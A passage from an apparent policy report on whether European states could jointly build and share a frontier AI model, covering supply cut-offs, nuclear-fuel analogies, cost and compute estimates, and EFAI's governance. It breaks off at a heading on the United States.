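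American customers also lost access under the US restrictions on Anthropic's models, so the episode is weak evidence that Washington would cut off allies to put pressure on them. It does show that a company cannot promise more access than its government permits. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, which is more worrying for foreign buyers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

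The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models kept working. Customers that could switch to an older model got somewhat worse results for less than three weeks, but those that had built their work around Fable 5 had to stop or rebuild.

The United States can also restrict access by controlling chip exports. In May, its export control agency, BIS (2026), confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips will be used outside China.

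Such controls matter to any consortium that runs its model on American chips. The US government could use similar rules to decide which countries the consortium may serve. This might prevent the consortium from keeping a promise of access to a non-member, even if all its members wanted to keep it.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence with satellite navigation. The United States stopped deliberately degrading its civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that friendly governments will duplicate a vital service because no assurance about it is fully credible.

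### Iran's share of a uranium plant

Buying a share in a joint facility does not always secure its output either. France organised the uranium enrichment consortium Eurodif in the 1970s with Belgium, Italy and Spain. Iran joined with an indirect 10% stake, through its 40% share of Sofidif, a company that owned 25% of Eurodif.

According to the Arms Control Association, the shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant. The loan would have entitled Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium, and Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iran Nuclear Overview* instead describes the $1 billion as payment for the stake and dates it to 1976.

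The plant began operating in 1979, the year of Iran's Islamic Revolution. The new government had little interest in nuclear power at first, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. A bitter legal dispute followed, and Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran. According to the *Statement by French Ministry of Foreign Affairs Spokesperson on Iran's Position*, Iran had no right to take enriched uranium and no access to the technology under agreements reached in 1991. Iran still owned 40% of Sofidif.

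Iran withdrew from Eurodif before its foreign partners cut it off, so the case does not prove that such partners will cut a member off, as people sometimes claim. It is more useful for showing that ownership and use are separate rights, and that a state can keep one while losing the other. A member of an AI consortium could likewise own a tenth of a model and have no right to run it.

Eurodif also shows that a treaty needs rules for a member that stops paying and later wants to return. The treaty could restore access once the member has paid its arrears. The other members may resist this if a hostile government has since taken power, because they agreed to supply its predecessor. But if they can suspend any government they distrust, every member could lose access because of how the others regard the result of its next election.

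### A reserve with rules fixed in advance

To make supply more reliable, the International Atomic Energy Agency instead owns a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which is used to make power station fuel. The reserve is at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan operates the site and regulates its safety and security, but the agency controls the uranium.

States normally buy their fuel on the market. The fuel bank is a last resort, and a state can buy from it only under certain conditions:

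- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant, and the state cannot obtain fuel in any other way.
- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, which lets inspectors check its nuclear material, and is complying with it.
- The state will not enrich, process or pass on the uranium without the agency's consent.

The IAEA's board approved the criteria for supplying fuel in advance. According to the agency, the director general decides whether each request meets them and keeps the board informed, so a country's rivals do not get a new vote on whether it deserves fuel. Politics can still influence the decision, because somebody has to judge whether the state is complying with its safeguards agreement.

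Nobody yet knows how well the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank would work in a real dispute. No state had asked for any of the uranium since the bank opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This could mean that the market has been reliable, or that the bank's existence discourages suppliers from cutting anyone off. Russia also maintains a reserve at Angarsk.

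### What a reserve for AI would need

An AI reserve would hold a copy of the model for use if the normal service failed. It would be harder to run than the fuel bank because uranium keeps for decades, while frontier models quickly go out of date. The consortium would have to deposit each new version soon after release, before any dispute began.

The reserve would also need its own chips, because many countries could not run a frontier model even if they had the weights. A country that receives nuclear fuel, by contrast, already has a reactor to use it in. Idle chips would lose value quickly, so the reserve might rent them out in normal times to customers who accepted interruptions. It would also need to limit how much each state could use, in case several lost access at once, and it could give priority to hospitals and power grids.

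The release rules could be fairly simple. For example, a state might qualify if its service had been down for 48 hours, it had paid its bills and inspectors had found no serious misuse. An independent official would apply these tests without asking the members. Users would have to agree not to copy the model or train an imitation on its answers, to match the fuel bank's ban on passing on uranium.

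Location is a harder problem. The reserve should be outside the country that provides the normal service, but if the reserve's chips or model are American, the US government would also have to promise in advance not to apply its export controls to it. The government would be giving up a power it used in June 2026, and a later administration might withdraw the promise.

The rules also have to cover models withdrawn for safety reasons. If the reserve had to obey every safety recall, a government could describe any cut-off as one, and the June order was officially about security. If the reserve ignored recalls, it might keep a dangerous model running. A reasonable compromise would be to return to the previous version, which had already been in use without serious trouble.

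### When a state would join, buy or wait

Suppose ten similar states are considering a joint model that costs $25 billion a year, or $2.5 billion each. Using the best model is worth $10 billion a year to each of them. A state could instead buy access from a foreign company for $1 billion, or wait for a slightly weaker published model that is worth $7 billion after the cost of running it. If a supplier cuts off a buyer, the buyer's benefit for that year falls from $10 billion to $2 billion, because it has to rebuild systems that depended on the model.

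If membership is completely reliable, joining is worth $7.5 billion a year. Buying is worth $8.6 billion if the chance of being cut off is 5%, since 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 − 1 = 8.6.

| Situation | Join | Buy | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5% chance of a cut-off | 7.5 | 8.6 | 7.0 | Buy |
| 20% chance of a cut-off | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.0 | Join |
| 20% chance of a cut-off, and a published model worth $8 billion | 7.5 | 7.4 | 8.0 | Wait |

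With the $7 billion published model, joining is the best choice only if the chance of a cut-off is above about 19%. But if a member faces more than about a 6% chance of losing access, whether through a dispute with the host or an American order, it would do better to wait.

The value of waiting depends on the task. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to be published, with the leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A state that mainly wants help with paperwork might hardly notice the difference, but its cyber defence agency probably would.

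Published models are not an entirely reliable supply either. China could stop its companies from releasing them, and American chip controls could slow those companies down. Kimi K3 is also expensive to run. It has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at half a byte per weight, one copy would need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Suppose the consortium offers outsiders its own model for $1 billion, with a reserve that holds the risk of losing access at 5%. An outsider would gain $8.6 billion a year and a member only $7.5 billion, so each member would rather be a customer. If two of the ten leave and pay the outsiders' price, the other eight must cover $23 billion, or about $2.9 billion each. Joining is still slightly better than waiting for a published model. If a third leaves, the remaining seven must pay more than $3.1 billion each and would be better off waiting, so the consortium would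 collapse even though all ten states wanted its model.

The consortium could prevent this by charging outsiders more. In this example, the price would have to exceed $2.1 billion to make membership the better deal. That price would exclude the poor countries that the Frontier AI Collaborative was meant to help.

A poor country would not pay $2.5 billion to join anyway, so giving it cheap access would not lose the consortium a member. The consortium could therefore set its price by national income, with low prices for countries that could not afford to join and high prices for those that could. It would have to stop companies in rich countries from buying access through poor countries. It could also give members benefits that non-members could not buy, such as a vote or first use of the machines when capacity is short.

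## What a consortium would cost and whether it could reach the frontier

Published budgets for a joint laboratory range from about €1 billion to about $500 billion. The plans differ in the periods they cover and the amount of equipment they include, but most of the gap comes from disagreement about how closely a laboratory has to match the American companies.

### Two price lists

The Centre for Future Generations estimated in 2024 that its laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, and the Centre kept that figure in its 2025 blueprint. Juijn and colleagues wanted the laboratory to have as much computing power as the leading companies by 2026. They thought this would take some 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two B200 AI chips. Their detailed estimate comes to €31.5 billion:

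- €13 billion for the superchips, at €65,000 each
- €5 billion for the connections between them
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year
- €1.5 billion for electricity
- €1 billion for other running costs

Two of these figures are inconsistent with the report's own assumptions. At €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity would cost about €0.9 billion, and the stated mark-ups for connections come to at least €5.6 billion. The two errors almost cancel, so the total is about right. But it covers only three years, and the Centre puts the average life of an AI chip at four, so the laboratory would have to start replacing its chips, its biggest purchase, soon after the initial funding ran out.

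Juijn and colleagues describe this large sum as the cautious choice. They expect the best models to take most of the market's revenue, so a cheaper project with a slightly worse model might earn almost nothing. If the research failed, the laboratory could still rent out its chips.

Leicht puts the cost of reaching the frontier at roughly $500 billion over four years:

- $275–300 billion for 3 million chips of the B200's generation and the data centres to hold them
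- $80 billion to keep voters on side, for example with cheaper electricity and payments to regions that host data centres
- $65 billion for staff
- $25 billion to rent chips and take over public supercomputers until the new sites are ready
- $25 billion to buy existing AI companies in the member countries
- $16 billion for energy, grid improvements and the use of foreign AI agents

These items total $486–511 billion. Leicht claims only that the figures are the right order of magnitude, and at least one looks too high. Paying 150 senior researchers $5–8 million a year for four years would cost at most $4.8 billion, but Leicht allows $10 billion.

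Both plans would employ about 3,000 people, but technical staff in Leicht's plan would cost more than $3 million each per year, nearly six times the Centre's average. Leicht wants to recruit mainly from the leading American companies. These companies pay partly in shares that may become very valuable, which a public project would have to match in cash. The Centre's salaries might attract good European academics, but probably not many people who have already trained a frontier model.

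### What the companies have

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier. Anthropic probably had more than a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

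A B200 does a little more than twice the work of an H100, so the Centre's 400,000 B200s would equal about 900,000 H100s. That would have been roughly half of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's compute quadruples again in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, the Centre's purchase would equal about an eighth of it by the end of the year. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent computing from xAI, so that contract alone could cost more than the Centre's annual budget of about $12 billion.

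| Plan or company | Period | Cost | AI chips |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| EFAI | First phase | More than €1 billion, plus public machine time | About 11,400, if its machine time ran all year |
| Centre for Future Generations | Three years | €31.5 billion | 400,000 B200s |
| Leicht | Four years | About $500 billion | 3 million of the B200's generation |
| OpenAI, compute only | 2026 | $50 billion | Equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 |

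Even Leicht's project would not overtake the leaders. After four years its chips would draw 5–6 gigawatts, the capacity some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have by the end of 2026. Leicht argues that a new laboratory could manage with less capacity than its rivals because it would not at first have to serve hundreds of millions of users. That is reasonable, but this advantage would shrink as the laboratory gained customers.

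The computing capacity needed to reach the frontier is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than tripled each year. A budget that looks competitive when governments negotiate it may be far too small by the time the site opens.

The growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute may slow before the end of the decade. According to Epoch AI, they have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they cannot do forever. Once they use most of the supply, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending each year, from a level already close to $1 trillion, for their compute to keep quadrupling annually. A consortium that survived until then might find it easier to keep up with the leaders, but it would be trying to buy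 chips in a very tight market.

### Dividing the bill

Governments could divide the cost in proportion to national income, as CERN does. If a laboratory with the Centre's budget used CERN's current percentages, Germany would pay about €2.1 billion a year and Estonia about €18 million. The formula is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate how much each country will benefit, though contributions in kind make it harder. A government that offers 50 million GPU-hours on an ageing supercomputer will want credit for them at the price of new chips, and the other members will object.

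If a consortium sells voting shares, as Intelsat did, countries that expect to gain more can pay more. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, propose a shareholder system that would pay dividends from commercial models. Leicht would add a rule that a state that leaves early loses what it put in.

Tying votes to total contributions becomes a problem when each model costs more than the last. Suppose a state pays €6 billion of the first €30 billion and receives 20% of the votes. If the next model requires another €60 billion, the state must pay €12 billion to keep its 20%, and if it pays nothing, its share falls to 6.7%. Within a few years, the richest members could control the laboratory without any change to the voting rules.

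A laboratory can also combine public and private money. EFAI's founding private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chip maker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). The EU is funding its gigafactories in a similar way. It offered €10 billion towards a €30 billion programme, according to the Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), so each public euro has to attract two more. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026) puts the money actually committed at only about €1 billion.

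Private partners reduce the burden on taxpayers, and their willingness to invest is some evidence that the project makes commercial sense. But some partners, such as AMD, also sell what the laboratory needs and could recover part of their contribution through the laboratory's orders.

A consortium can also promise each paying country contracts in return, as the European Space Agency does. This makes the contribution easier to defend in parliament, because much of the money comes back as jobs, but it also raises the cost. Suppose the laboratory needs 400 megawatts of data centres, and the cheapest country can build them for €12 million per megawatt. Building them all there would cost €4.8 billion. If four members each insist on hosting 100 megawatts, at costs of €12 million, €14 million, €16 million and €18 million per megawatt, the total rises to €6 billion, or 25% more.

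Guaranteed work also gives suppliers little reason to keep their prices low, as at Airbus. Smaller orders get smaller discounts, and splitting the chips between countries makes training less efficient. Juijn and colleagues note that Europe's existing supercomputer programme spread its money so widely that each machine's budget could cover only about 5,000 GB200s, a fortieth of what they thought a competitive laboratory needed.

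A laboratory would probably do best to fund training through contributions based on members' national income and charge separately for use of the finished model. Votes would then not be tied to ever larger payments, and heavy users would still pay more. If governments insisted on getting work in return, the laboratory could assign them the work of adapting models to local languages and industries, which is easier to divide among countries than a training cluster.

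### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

EFAI's most valuable public contribution may be computing time. The Élysée announced that participating countries plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. That is nearly half the capacity of Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, or about a ninth of a planned gigafactory with 100,000 chips. At the $1.50 an hour that Tan and colleagues assumed for their pilot, the computing time would be worth $150 million a year, which is just over a day of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

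These hours could still train a large model. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum, it performs 1.44×10¹⁸ an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million GPU-hours, or a little more than eight months of EFAI's allowance.

The result depends heavily on the type of chip, which the announcement does not specify. The table makes the same 40% assumption for each.

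| Chip | Useful operations a second | GPU-hours for 10²⁶ operations | Years of EFAI's allowance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A100, released in 2020 | 1.25×10¹⁴ | 222 million | 2.2 |
| H100, released in 2022 | 4×10¹⁴ | 69 million | 0.7 |
| B200, released in 2024 | 9×10¹⁴ | 31 million | 0.3 |

The calculation also assumes that all the chips are in one place and available at the same time. If governments supplied the hours on several national supercomputers, EFAI could use them for many small experiments but would struggle to combine them for one large run.

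Speed matters as well as quantity. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in 29 days. If it found a serious mistake, it could fix the problem and start again the next month, while EFAI would have lost most of a year.

EFAI also could not use all its compute for one training run, because its researchers would need some to test ideas. Leicht warns that the low training costs reported for some Chinese models leave out such experiments. If EFAI reserved 30% of its computing hours for its main model, it would need more than two years to complete 10²⁶ operations on H100s.

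Serving users would take another large share. Suppose the model uses 200 billion weights to process each token (a fragment of a word), with two operations per weight, and a million people each use 100,000 tokens a day, as they might if AI agents worked for them. Chips are often less efficient at answering requests than at training, so suppose each chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The service would then need about 40 million GPU-hours a year. EFAI could leave this service to companies, since its founders describe it as an open research laboratory, but a consortium that promised its members reliable access would have to provide it itself.

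### Chips or know-how

An allowance that covers one run of 10²⁶ operations looks much better given the evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, and that better methods have contributed more than extra compute to recent progress.

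backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from attempting tasks. So Anthropic has not left out an expensive part of the process. But a reply to the post points out that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more. One outside estimate, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, is 1.3×10²⁷ operations for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. On H100s that would take about 900 million GPU-hours, or nine years of EFAI's allowance.

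The machine time promised to EFAI would therefore be enough, on paper, to train a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models, though perhaps not the strongest, but it would not cover the research needed to learn how. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a laboratory whose methods were a year out of date would need 417 million GPU-hours to match a run that took a leading company 69 million. If its methods were two years out of date, it would need 2.5 billion, or 25 years of EFAI's allowance.

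The sixfold figure is an average, and some improvements may help only very large models. Still, it suggests that being a year behind in know-how could cost a consortium more than it could save on chips.

Some of that know-how is public, and some takes little compute to produce. FlashAttention, a widely used technique that speeds up a central part of a language model's calculation, took about 6×10²⁰ operations to develop, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). At the speed assumed for an H100, that is around 430 GPU-hours. EFAI could pay for thousands of experiments of that size.

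But chips and knowledge are hard to separate. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better methods account for 60% to 80% of AI progress, and notes that finding them takes experiments as well as people. Kaplan also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company with 150 times as many chips as EFAI can test far more ideas and try the promising ones at full scale. So the low cost of a final training run helps more with copying a known method than with catching up to a company that keeps finding new ones.

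The companies guard their research findings. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal evidence on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help other developers move faster.

Leicht's solution is to hire people who already know the methods, an approach Leicht calls "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage". This may stop working, because companies increasingly divide their work so that each researcher knows less of the whole, and AI agents now do some of the work that once gave people knowledge they could take to a new employer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research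 and development in August 2026, under human supervision. A consortium would begin without comparable agents and would have to rent them from the companies it wanted to catch. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for building rival ones.

### What pooled European training has produced

Public efforts are still far from this scale. Europe's most ambitious joint training project so far is OpenEuroLLM, in which European research groups and companies are building open models for all the official EU languages. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced in December that it had received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four of Europe's shared supercomputers. It was the first AI project to win this kind of access across several centres.

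At the speed assumed for H100s, 10 million GPU-hours would supply about a seventh of the computing needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The real share is probably smaller, because two of the four machines use older or slower chips. The project planned to use most of the time to test the design of its flagship models on smaller ones. By then, its main results were shared methods and experimental models that could not compete at the frontier.

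This is weak evidence that a joint frontier laboratory would fail, since OpenEuroLLM was neither funded nor asked to build one. The project does show that European institutions can cooperate on training and win computing time on one another's machines. EFAI's planned annual allowance would be ten times OpenEuroLLM's.

Juijn and colleagues are more critical of ALT-EDIC, a separate project in which 16 EU countries set out to train models in their own languages. They consider its total budget of less than €100 million far too small to build competitive models. They also argue that good local data cannot make up for the lack of funding, because large multilingual models have repeatedly outperformed smaller ones designed for a single language.

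### Whether half a project is worth anything

Leicht goes further and argues that a project too small to reach the frontier is not worth starting as a way to secure access. Leicht reasons that if the US government keeps the best models for itself and a few favoured buyers, a laboratory that trails the leaders cannot study or imitate them, and its second-best model leaves its members exposed to anyone who has a better one. If the best models remain on sale, a country does better to buy them.

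Followers also find it harder to keep up as AI takes over more of the research. A company with the best coding agents can use them to build its next model, while a follower has to use weaker ones. Leicht expects a fully funded project to produce a model a few months behind the frontier soon after its first data centres open, and a frontier model within about two years of the project's launch. It would then have to keep building new models, because each one stays at the frontier for only about three months.

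This is a strong argument against calling a small laboratory "sovereign", but it leaves out a third possibility: suppliers usually sell their best models but sometimes withdraw them, as happened in June 2026. A model six months behind the frontier could keep hospitals and ministries working during a few weeks without access, and might help buyers negotiate better terms with a supplier. Leicht accepts that laboratories behind the frontier have these uses and supports encouraging them through ordinary economic policy. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long a cut-off would last and how much better the unavailable models would be.

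Spending $500 billion would not guarantee success, because Washington could block exports of the chips the project needs once it looked serious. Leicht proposes that the coalition respond by threatening to withhold chip-making machines and materials, and hopes that Nvidia, which depends on them, would lobby for the sales to continue. The coalition would then be risking its best bargaining tools as well as its money.

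### The case for a different technical approach

Supporters of a smaller laboratory can reply that it could pursue the neglected approaches that Juijn and colleagues recommend instead of following the American companies. One example is "neurosymbolic" systems, which combine a trained model with explicit rules of reasoning. The Élysée similarly presents EFAI as a place for research that is too slow for venture capital and needs too much computing for universities.

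This would be a good use of €1 billion, because a laboratory can test many ideas on small models. If it ran ten independent programmes, each with a 10% chance of a major success, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. Leicht thinks such projects are fine as part of a larger portfolio but calls them long shots. If a better approach exists, a company with far more compute and talent may well find it first.

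Juijn and colleagues' argument for buying 200,000 superchips also implies a limit on how much a different approach could save. They expect any promising method to need a great deal of compute before it can compete, and exploring several at once takes more compute than exploring one. A new approach might delay the large expense until the researchers knew what to build, but probably would not avoid it.

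Governments could agree in advance to provide more money if a small version of the model met a published target. For language models, one possible test is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own trends in this measure. The consortium would have to test its model on the same text for the comparison to be useful. An approach that did not train on text would need another test.

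Without a commitment to pay for the next stage, the laboratory might make a discovery that others turned into a product. EFAI's founders want it to practise open science, so OpenAI or Google could read its results and try them on a much larger scale within weeks. That might be good for science, and for safety if the new method was more reliable, but it would leave Europe as dependent as before.

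## What governments have done

Governments can cooperate on AI without sharing control of a model, for example by announcing that they intend to work together, sharing computers, doing joint research or founding a joint laboratory. Joint custody of a frontier model's weights would be a bigger commitment than any of these, because each government would have to accept limits on how it could run and copy the model.

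| What states share | Main examples | What each state gets |
|---|---|---|
| An intention | The 2024 promise of a European AI research council, the 2026 Paris Call | A public promise |
| Computing | Europe's shared supercomputers and planned gigafactories | Machine time |
| Research | RAISE, an EU programme for AI in science | Findings, training and donated tools |
| A laboratory | EFAI | Some influence over what the laboratory studies |
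| Custody of frontier weights | No public example | A say in who runs and copies the model |

### From a research council to data centres

The European proposals began with one sentence in *Europe's Choice*, the political guidelines Ursula von der Leyen published in July 2024 when she sought a second term as president of the European Commission. She promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources the way CERN does.

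In February 2025 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared planned AI gigafactories to CERN, a comparison she had previously made for a proposed AI research council. The gigafactories were part of InvestAI, which she announced at a summit in Paris. Cyprus News Agency reported that InvestAI included €20 billion for up to five of them. The research council would have brought scientists together to work on common problems, whereas a gigafactory is a very large data centre where scientists and companies can each pursue their own projects.

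The Commission planned to open the formal call for bids in early 2026 but did not open it until 30 July. By then the programme had grown to seven sites and €30 billion, a third of it public money. The average budget per site rose only slightly, from €4 billion to about €4.3 billion. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain backed plans for the largest sites, as Haeck (2026) reported in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*.

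The seven sites would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres, according to the Associated Press. That would help European developers, who now rely heavily on American cloud companies. In a June report to the European Parliament, the Commission warned that this reliance exposes data to foreign access and could interrupt essential services.

Gigafactories add computing capacity, but that does not produce a joint model. Companies bid to build them, and a customer that trains a model at one would normally keep the weights. Governments could reserve computing time for a common project, though they would first have to agree on one.

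### Research together, models apart

The European Commission launched a pilot of RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) in late 2025 to help scientists use AI in their research. According to the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York, the Commission plans to expand RAISE in stages under the EU budget for 2028–2034. It also plans to work with member states, researchers and companies to decide how to govern RAISE in the long term and pool resources for it.

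In October 2026 the Commission also began asking companies and foundations for contributions. The first donors included Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Donors can offer computing time, data, training or access to advanced models, and must promise support that goes beyond their direct commercial interests. These contributions could be very useful to a university that cannot afford such tools, but a company that donates access to its model still controls the model.

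On 18 June 2026 the German research centre DFKI and its French counterpart Inria agreed to set up a joint AI centre, which DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's digital sovereignty* (2026) describes as open and binational. The two institutes already worked together, so they had less to negotiate than seven governments founding a new laboratory.

The next day the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA to build a frontier model in all 24 official EU languages. The Italian company Domyn leads the consortium, and the model will be open source, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Of all the official European projects, this one is the most clearly committed to producing a frontier model. The project avoids the question of who should hold the model, because anyone will be able to download it.

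Germany is also funding *Next Frontier AI*, a €125 million contest run by its innovation agency, SPRIND, to create three European frontier laboratories as private companies. If one succeeds, its owners will control the model. Backing private laboratories alongside a joint one is a sensible hedge, but it gives the joint laboratory rivals for staff and computing.

The programme with the most participating states funds industrial AI. Nineteen EU countries launched it in September to put more than €10 billion into the technology, as Krempl (2026) reported in *Europe's billion-euro offensive*. It is an "Important Project of Common European Interest", an EU legal category that lets governments subsidise companies more generously than usual if the work benefits several countries. Each government mostly funds companies on its own territory. EFAI has seven member states and about a tenth of the money.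 The difference suggests that governments find it easier to cooperate when their spending stays at home, although industrial AI may also look like a safer investment.

### How EFAI came about

EFAI grew out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission introduced as part of its strategy to spread the use of AI. The OECD's summary, *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), describes an effort to coordinate research, infrastructure and governance so that Europe could develop highly capable models.

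France, Germany and the European Commission announced plans for an AI laboratory in November 2025. By January 2026, 30 leading researchers supported it and the launch was due in late March, according to an internal document that Bertuzzi (2026) described in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. The founders wanted a non-profit that would do research at too early a stage for companies to sell, attract top scientists and help them start new firms.

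The early research plans covered four areas, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*:

- reinforcement learning
- agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision
- physical AI, such as the systems that control robots
- world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change

In February the founders had still not decided on the laboratory's funding, location or leadership. In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations was already calling the laboratory the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative, which was premature. Its list of what the laboratory still needed was more useful, and included a clear mission, a way to share resources, suitable security, and leaders who understood both technology and politics.

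The leaders presented EFAI at a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026, more than eight months late. By then, Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland had joined France and Germany. The delay may have been worth it if it led the new members to contribute, but it also used up much of the time in which Europe hoped to catch up.

Von der Leyen told the same summit that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous. But most of the money announced there was for other projects. Eighty companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Mistral and ASML also agreed to develop computing capacity in Europe.

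### What the founders have promised

EFAI's private partners include AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. If the private partners' €800 million is part of the initial funding of just over €1 billion, as seems likely, companies will provide most of that funding. CERN's funding, by contrast, is purely public, which CAIRNE regards as essential.

The participating states' largest announced contribution is 100 million GPU-hours a year. The Élysée says the countries are planning to provide this, whereas it calls the private money a commitment. Until the states name the machines and reserve the time, EFAI's researchers cannot know which experiments they will be able to run.

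Accounts of the laboratory's purpose differ. Telecompaper describes a joint laboratory for frontier models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. The Élysée describes research that goes "beyond large language models" and stresses new companies and scientific talent. These aims can overlap, since a new method might lead to a frontier model. But the founders have not promised a model that ministries and hospitals could use if a foreign supplier cut them off.

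EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Such a committee can help choose better projects, but it usually has no power over the governments and companies that pay for them.

### What EFAI still has to settle

The founders want EFAI to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body that three or more EU states can set up for a joint digital project. At the launch, the EDIC still needed approval, which the Commission promised to speed up. An EDIC's statutes set out its members' rights and contributions, so several of the most important terms will remain provisional until EFAI's statutes are in force.

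| Question | Announced | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Seven states and the Commission started it, with private partners | Terms for later members and for countries outside the EU |
| Who decides? | The states plan to use an EDIC | How to divide votes, and how much influence private partners will have |
| Who pays? | More than €1 billion to start, plus planned machine time | How the states will divide their share, and who will pay for a larger second phase |
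| Who holds the weights? | The laboratory will practise open science | Who will own a model, and where to store one that is too dangerous to publish |
| Who gets access? | The laboratory will help to create new companies | Whether it will publish weights as well as findings, and what the new companies may keep for themselves |

The Digital Commons EDIC gives some idea of how EFAI might work. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Luxembourg founded it in October 2025 to support open-source software and other shared digital tools. Poland and Finland are among its observers, so all seven of EFAI's founders already take part. Any EU state may join, and the founding states chose its director unanimously, according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects*. The director was due to start on 1 April 2026, about six months after the EDIC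 began. EFAI will have to move at a similar speed to open by the end of June 2027, as planned.

The EU law that created EDICs in 2022 lets the member states of each consortium decide how to divide their votes. EFAI could give each state one vote, as CERN does, or tie votes to contributions. The Commission helped to launch EFAI, but under the law it would have only a non-voting seat in the members' assembly and a veto over work that certain EU programmes help to fund.

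Membership rules that suit shared software may not suit a frontier model. The Digital Commons EDIC can admit new members easily because they gain little beyond what they could already download. If EFAI kept a valuable model closed, the first seven states might want later members to pay for a share of the earlier work, as new members do at CERN. EFAI could charge new members little if it published everything, but they would then have less reason to join.

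Open science also conflicts with creating new companies. Suppose EFAI's researchers find a much cheaper way to train agents. If they publish it at once, a European start-up will have little advantage over Google beyond hiring the people who invented it. If the start-up gets exclusive rights for two years, taxpayers in seven countries will have paid for one company's head start, and its investors may sell it to an American buyer, as happened with Britain's DeepMind. A compromise would be to publish the findings and give European companies early help in using them, though American companies have more computing power to exploit them.

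The private partners make ownership harder to settle. AMD could benefit if EFAI's methods ran well on AMD chips, even if EFAI published everything, but a partner that hoped to sell the finished model would want some exclusive rights. The states' bargaining position is strongest before the partners have paid, so they should settle ownership before training anything valuable.

### The United States

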